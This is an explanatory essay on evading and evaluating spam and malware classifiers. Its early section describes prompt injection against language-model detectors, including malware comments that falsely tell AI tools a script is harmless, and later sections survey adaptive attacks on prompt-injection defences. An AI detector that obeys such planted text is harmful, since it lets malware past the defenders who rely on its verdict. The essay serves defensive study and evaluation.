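Some defenders now use language models to classify suspicious files or messages. Such a model can use more of the meaning than a filter that adds up word weights. For example, it can detect that a sender claims to be a bank but asks for something no bank would ask for.

A language model used as a detector receives the defender's instructions and the suspicious text as one sequence of words. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in that sequence reliably separates the defender's instructions from sentences in the text being checked. An attacker can therefore include text that addresses the model in an attempt to influence its verdict, a technique called prompt injection.

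A good word such as "phoneme" can lower a linear filter's score only by its own weight, regardless of the sentence it appears in, whereas a sentence can change how a language model treats everything else in the file. The effect on a language model therefore doesn't have to grow with the amount of added text. Good words may also work against a language model if it has learned to associate some vocabulary with legitimate mail.

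*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos, surveys real attempts to get past detectors. It describes 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a short script to which the attacker had added a comment telling AI tools, falsely, that the script was harmless. The comment had no effect when the script ran. Over the next 15 months, it appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

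In Talos' tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate is low for an attacker who needs to get one particular file through, but adding a comment takes almost no work. A defender who relies on the model's verdict alone should still find it worrying. The defender could ask the model three times and block the file if any answer is "malicious". If the runs were independent, all three would go wrong only about 4% of the time, but they probably aren't, because the same text influences the model each time. The rule would also block more legitimate files.

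Fetterman argues that these attempts are always detectable because the model has to be able to read them. This is more convincing for programs than for mail. Few legitimate programs contain sentences that tell an AI model what to conclude about them, so such text is a sign of malice, and Talos searches for it. Emails are written in ordinary language, and people may have innocent reasons to write about AI tools or to address one. The 35% therefore can't be used as an estimate for spam or phishing filters. A spammer also writes the whole body of the message, and the software may read text that the recipient never sees, as with the phishing pages that fooled Chrome's filter.

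The survey also doesn't show how common the technique is. Talos found the samples by looking for text aimed at models, so it would have missed attempts in forms it didn't anticipate.

Fetterman recommends building the analysis so that it always treats text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This is the right principle, but a warning in the prompt can't enforce it alone, because the warning is also just text in the model's input. It is safer to limit what the model's answer can do. If a "malicious" verdict can block a file but a "harmless" one can't overrule the other checks, an attacker gains little by getting the model to call a file harmless. The drawback, as with a detector whose weights can't be negative, is that the defender can no longer use the model to unblock legitimate files that the other checks have blocked.

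### What cheaper search and rewriting change

An attacker has to pay for the search that finds a disguise, and then for each copy that he rewrites. Let S be the cost of the search, r the cost of rewriting one copy, v the average income from each copy that gets through, and n the number that get through before the defender reacts. Ignoring his other expenses, the attacker's profit is

profit = n × (v − r) − S

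and the attack is worthwhile if n is greater than S / (v − r).

Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 searching for a version that gets past the detector, then sends identical copies that earn $2 on average per delivery. He breaks even after 5,000 deliveries. If AI agents reduce the cost of the search to $1,000, he needs only 500. Smaller campaigns become profitable, and the defender gets a tenth as many examples to learn from before the attacker breaks even.

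Some evidence suggests that attackers need less time to prepare attacks when they use AI. *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days*, published by Compare the Cloud, relays a finding from Sophos' 2026 security report that work that would have taken a human team several weeks was ready in days. From records of prompts that attackers had left on computers, Cisco Talos concluded that skilled attackers got more out of AI than novices, who were using it to put together malware full of bugs.

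Cheaper rewriting lets attackers send every victim a different version. If rewriting each copy takes $50 of a person's time, an attacker who earns $2 per copy will send identical ones, and the defender can block them all after the first report. If a model rewrites each copy for 10 cents, the attacker can make each one different and still break even after 527 copies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November that Google had discovered PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to have a language model rewrite its code every hour, which would make a list of known files useless against it.

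But a rewritten program still has to do the same work, so new code that steals the same passwords in the same way may get past a signature and still be caught by a product that watches behaviour, as happened with the FunkSec versions. Rewriting therefore helps the attacker less against a defender who relies on conserved features than against one who relies on recognising copies. Conserved features are harder to find in mail. Sophos (2026) reports that AI is making scams more convincing across languages, so clumsy wording is becoming a less useful warning sign, though a scam must still ask the victim for something.

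Writing malware is only part of an attacker's expenses, because he also has to get into a victim's network, run servers and turn what he steals into money. Kaye sees AI helping with some of this work, such as generating phishing pages and checking stolen card numbers, and she now finds hundreds of apps in advertising-fraud campaigns that used to involve tens. She hasn't seen large changes in the price of stolen accounts that she could attribute to AI. In mid-2026, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, thought that AI-assisted attacks didn't yet require companies to redesign their defences. Sophos had found no confirmed case of a criminal's AI agent running a whole attack, but it warned that criminals' use of AI lags behind what the models can do.

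A vendor can use the same cheap agents as attackers to read the research and find disguises for adversarial training, and it can give them full access to the model and its scores. But the vendor also has to check that each change doesn't make the detector flag legitimate files. A mistake reaches all its customers at once, while a failed experiment wastes only a few minutes of the attacker's computing time.

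The attacker's remaining difficulty is getting verdicts from the detector. The winners of the 2021 contest used weeks of skilled work to save a few hundred queries, and agents may soon make that work easy. But agents can't supply a copy of the target product or an account on the target mail service, and using either one can expose the attacker, as happened with the alerts from the Sophos laboratory. As the rest of the search gets easier, defenders gain more from checking who is testing their detectors.

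## Evaluating a classifier against an opponent who adapts

Developers have to judge a new classifier before attackers have responded to it. Held-out data and collections of old evasion tricks can include only responses to earlier classifiers, so the evaluation needs someone who tries to evade the new one.

Published research often falls short of this. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of them, the data didn't fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the classifier had learned in some way from information it wouldn't have in use, such as data from the future. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, and more than half tested only in the laboratory.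 These counts include errors the papers partly dealt with.

The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Survey responses covered 13 of the papers, and every respondent accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the errors. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still lists the same ten errors and recommends reading about them before designing an experiment.

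An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how such an error can mislead. They combined 10,000 legitimate apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. A detector using Drebin's features caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%. The web address of Google Play had been one of the five strongest signs of a legitimate app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were legitimate in both tests.

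### State the threat model

The evaluation starts with the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that without one, claims about a defence are either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A spammer who may change anything, for example, can always send a legitimate message instead. A testable claim would be that a spammer who sees only the classifier's verdicts and adds at most 50 words gets fewer than 10% of his messages through.

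Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, offer a scheme for describing the attacker. The designer states the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights and the classifier's answers. The designer also states whether the attacker can influence the training data, how many items he controls, and which features he can change and by how much. The evaluator then works out the attack that best serves the goal within those limits.

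Carlini and colleagues accept the assumption that part of a classifier stays secret only if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and attackers can't extract it with queries. A spam filter's weights meet neither condition.

### Fix the false positive rate

A filter that blocks all mail has a detection rate of 100%, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. The false positive rate must also be low enough for the filter to be usable. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate items. If there are 100 legitimate items for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise ten false alarms for the same 99 attacks.

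Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes many legitimate items. With 10,000 legitimate messages, that rate gives about ten false positives, with a standard error of about three. With 100,000, it gives about 100, with a standard error of ten. The developer should choose the threshold on separate data, since choosing it on the test data makes the result look better than it is. If the classifier is meant to handle future items, this data should be newer than the training data and older than the test data.

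Suppose two filters each block 0.1% of legitimate mail. Filter A catches 99% of ordinary attacks but only 40% of adapted ones, meaning messages that a spammer has changed to get past the filter. Filter B catches 97% and 85%. Let q be the share of attacks that are adapted. Biggio and colleagues describe malicious data as a mixture of changed and unchanged items, so the overall detection rate is a weighted average:

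A: 0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.99 − 0.59q

B: 0.97 × (1 − q) + 0.85 × q = 0.97 − 0.12q

Filter B is better when

0.97 − 0.12q > 0.99 − 0.59q

0.47q > 0.02

q > 0.02 / 0.47 ≈ 0.043

B therefore catches more once about 4.3% of attacks are adapted. The table shows how many of 1,000 attacks each filter misses.

| Share of attacks adapted | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 4.3% | 35 | 35 |
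| 10% | 69 | 42 |
| 50% | 305 | 90 |
| 100% | 600 | 150 |

An ordinary held-out test corresponds to the first row, where A misses a third as many attacks as B. If a missed adapted attack does more harm than a missed ordinary one, B becomes the better choice at a lower share of adapted attacks. With five times the harm, the break-even share falls to about 0.9%.

The calculation treats q as fixed, but spammers decide whether to adapt after they see how well adapting works. Adapting a message raises its chance of delivery from 1% to 60% against A, but only from 3% to 15% against B. If a delivered message earns $1 and adapting it costs 20 cents, adapting raises a spammer's expected revenue per message by 59 cents against A and 12 cents against B. He therefore adapts all his messages to A and none to B, so A catches 40% of his spam and B catches 97%. The share of adapted attacks that a provider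 sees with its current filter may be a poor estimate of the share it will see with the next one.

### Raise the attacker's budget

The figures of 40% and 85% apply to only one level of attacker effort. A filter that catches 85% of spam when spammers add ten words might catch none when they add 30. The evaluator should therefore repeat the attack at increasing levels of effort and plot the detection rate against them. Researchers call this plot a security evaluation curve.

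Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for eight linear spam filters, which used either support vector machines or logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 messages of a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. The attacker knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each spam message. The attacker changed the words with the largest weights first.

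The eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack but declined at very different rates under attack. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every budget, but a designer who tested only on unaltered mail would have had no reason to prefer it.

After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, all the spam got through, even at a false positive rate of 10%. That was the highest rate Biggio and colleagues considered, and it is far too high for a real mailbox. However, they changed lists of features instead of writing emails, and they treated every word as equally hard to change. The curves are better evidence for ranking these filters than for predicting how many words a real spammer would need to change.

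For a poisoning attack, the budget can be the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. Biggio and colleagues tested this on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. They compared a setting that made the detector follow individual training examples closely with a smoother one. The close-fitting detector did slightly better when nobody attacked, but fell behind once attack traffic made up about 1% of the training data, because it had learned to accept anything close to a training example, including those the attacker had planted. The smoother detector's performance hardly declined until that share passed 30%.

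A flat curve can mean that the filter is strong or that the simulated attacker is incompetent. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks to tell these apart:

- **A larger budget should never reduce the attacker's success.** With no limit at all, he should always succeed, if only by sending something legitimate.
- **Doubling the time spent searching should make little difference.** If it helps a lot, the evaluator stopped the search too early.
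- **An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less.** He can always ignore the extra information.

In the PDF attacks of Dang and colleagues, the attacker who saw only verdicts did better than the one who saw scores. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the results of the attack that used scores understated what an attacker with scores could achieve.

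When an evaluator tries several attacks, an item counts as evasive if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 files past the detector and a second gets a different 40 past. An evaluator who reports only the best attack's success rate would report 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets 80% of the files through.

A limit on how much the attacker can change a file means little for malware, so the evaluator could instead plot detection against the attacker's budget of queries, hours of skilled work or money.

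### Let the attacker know the defence

The attacker in the test should know how the defence works and design an attack for it. Many developers instead run a set of known attacks, and if the classifier stops them all, they call it robust. But the best attack that somebody has tried can only be as good as the best possible attack or worse:

success of the best possible attack ≥ success of the best attack tried

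Testing a classifier against known attacks shows only the minimum that attackers can achieve. The developer needs to know the maximum, which testing alone can't establish. A serious attempt to beat the defence makes a large gap between the two less likely.

Known attacks are a weak test of a new defence because they were developed against older ones. For example, some attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the classifier's score. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can then change the result abruptly, so the attacker can no longer use the slope as a guide. But inputs that fool the network may still exist. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows about such a defence can look for them in other ways, such as sending queries and watching the verdicts.

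By 2020, most researchers had accepted that they should test each defence with attacks designed to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, including k-Winners-Take-All. Almost all had been tested this way, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past every one.

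Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this testing, because each defence needs its own analysis. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, and none was a spam or malware filter, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for such filters. It does show that developers can honestly try to break their own defence and still miss a simple attack.

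Defences against prompt injection have since gone through the same cycle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences reported to stop almost all attacks in public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The attacks in that study got past 12 defences, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences for Google's Gemini model with attacks tailored to each defence, so that the results wouldn't depend on the defences staying secret.

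It is harder to establish how much more often adapted attacks succeed than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adapted ones. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adapted ones only 40, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. Part of the difference may come from this choice of cases.

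In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded against one model only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so a low success rate with a defence would not show that the defence works. Evaluators should always attack an undefended version for comparison. The adapted attack also did worse than the fixed one in a few cases, mostly against weak defences, so fixed attacks are still worth running alongside adapted ones.

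Privacy research has found a similar pattern. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against an attacker trying to work out which data a language model's developers had used. One defence reduced the attacker's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score rose to 0.694 when the attacker took the defence into account.

### Malware that antivirus products first missed

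Designing attacks against a particular defence takes skilled work, so developers also need a test that takes less effort but is harder than ordinary held-out data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides one for malware. Its dataset contains over 3.2 million files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. These include a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that five or more unrelated products detected after at least 30 days.

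Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure of overall performance that is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware.

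This drop looks larger than it should because half of the files in the first test were malicious, compared with only about 2% in the second. If the classifier had also caught 94.48% of the challenge files, it would have flagged 5,966 malicious files and 3,030 of the 303,000 legitimate ones. Its precision would have been 66%, compared with 99% in the ordinary test, even though it was working equally well.

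Two other results show that the challenge files really were harder to detect. The chance that a random malicious file gets a lower score than a random legitimate one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each, rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Another test included 2,709 malicious files from families that were absent from the training data. They made up less than 1% of the files, an even smaller share than in the challenge test, yet the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992. The files that antivirus products had missed were therefore harder to detect than files from new families.

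A classifier that does well on the challenge set hasn't been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. If the people who wrote these files were trying to evade anything, it was probably the antivirus products of the time. Some files may have gone undetected only because they were new. The set also leaves out the malware that those products still missed when Joyce and colleagues checked again. Like results on any fixed test set, good results on this one will mean less as developers tune their classifiers to it.

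Joyce and colleagues also discarded files whose labels remained uncertain. Arp and colleagues advise against removing such files from test data, because a classifier in use will encounter difficult cases too.

### Check that the items work, then attack again

The evaluator has to confirm that each disguised item still works, as Xu and colleagues did with PDFs, so that broken malware doesn't count as a success for the attacker. For spam, someone has to read the altered messages and judge whether they would still sell anything.

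If the defender changes the classifier after the test, the old attacks become another fixed set, not adapted to the new version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for a new attack on every modified defence, and compares the last of these attacks to the final test on held-out data. A defender who keeps repairing a classifier until it withstands a particular attack has in effect trained it on that attack.

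After each round of retraining, the evaluation should measure how much effort the attack now takes, as in the stronger test of retraining against good words. Suppose an attacker must add 20 good words per message to get half of the spam through at first, 35 after one round of retraining and 36 after the next. The second round added almost no protection, even though it stopped every message from the previous attack.

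McFadden and colleagues distinguish between the changes an attacker can make and the strategy for choosing among them. An evaluator can use this distinction to find out why a retrained detector fails. If a better strategy defeats the detector using the same changes, the earlier attacks were too weak. If the detector fails only when the attacker can make new changes, the threat model omitted those changes.

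Some defences also change during an attack, for example by recognising a series of similar queries and blocking the sender. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) distinguishes attacks fitted to a defence in advance from attacks that keep adjusting as they run, and studies defences that adjust in the same way. To test such a defence, the evaluator has to attack the running system, since a frozen copy of the classifier wouldn't adjust.

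It helps if someone other than the developer carries out the attack. A developer who has spent months building a defence must then try to break it, and Carlini and colleagues warn that people easily fool themselves at this point. They counted one paper that re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. In one re-examination, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. A vendor can save outside testers most of this work by giving them the trained model and the code.

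### Test the whole system

A classifier usually works with other defences, and an attacker can sometimes get past the whole system by beating only one of them, though people often assume that all must be beaten. Biggio and colleagues tested this on a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint. It combined the two scores into one decision, and wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors when set to accept 90% of genuine users. An impostor with a perfect copy of the right person's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. A very good fingerprint score could outweigh a poor face score, much as good words in a spam message can outweigh incriminating ones.

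The result applies to systems that add up evidence. If each layer could reject the person by itself, a copied fingerprint wouldn't help with the face check. But even separate layers can fail together. Suppose two malware detectors each miss 10% of disguised files. Only 1% of the files get past both if their mistakes are independent, but possibly up to 10% do if both rely on the same features. To measure the combined miss rate, an evaluator has to run the same disguised files through both detectors.

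An evaluation should include the workload of the analysts who check a detector's alerts, because an attacker can overload them. Suppose a company's detector raises 60 alerts a day and its analysts can check 80. An attacker submits 200 strange but harmless files, and the number of alerts rises to 260. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they now check about 31% of them, so they miss most of the real attacks that the detector flagged. A test of the detector alone would count all of those attacks as caught, so the evaluation should count how many attacks someone actually stops. It should also check whether the disguised items still fool their recipients.

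### Does worst-case testing overstate the danger?

Critics can object that an evaluation like this prepares the defender for an attacker who may never appear. McFadden and colleagues say that attacks in malware research often assume access to training data, features or scores that a real attacker wouldn't have. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect fingerprint copies may be too pessimistic. A company that takes the 70% figure literally might buy expensive sensors while intruders get in with stolen passwords.

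Preparing a filter for adapted attacks can also make it less accurate in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. In the two-filter example, if only 2% of attacks are adapted, a provider misses 22 of every 1,000 attacks with A and 32 with B, so choosing B because it did better in the worst case would let ten more through.

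This is a good argument for realistic threat models and for reporting the whole curve instead of its worst point, but a weaker one for testing only against attackers who know little. Outsiders obtained Chrome's weights and Proofpoint's scores, so a defender can't rely on attackers staying ignorant. A filter that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but the reverse isn't true.

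If the filter fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it, the evaluator still has to find out how a more typical attacker would do, and can repeat the test with one who sees only the filter's verdicts and is limited to, say, 1,000 queries. If the first attacker gets 90% of his spam through and the second 15%, the filter depends heavily on secrecy. The provider then knows how much more spam could get through if the weights leaked, and can decide how much to spend on protecting them.

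Testing the simplest attacks first also avoids unnecessary work. Tramèr and colleagues start with simple attacks and add complexity only when those fail. If adding common English words already gets most spam through, the provider has to fix that before paying anyone to compute the best possible disguise. Reports of real attacks can help the evaluator decide which simple attacks to try.

The share of adapted attacks is harder to estimate, because the provider is least likely to notice the ones that succeed. Without a good estimate, the provider can compare how many more attacks it would miss with each wrong choice. If it chooses B and nobody adapts, it misses 20 more attacks per 1,000 than with A. If it chooses A and everybody adapts, it misses 450 more per 1,000 than with B.
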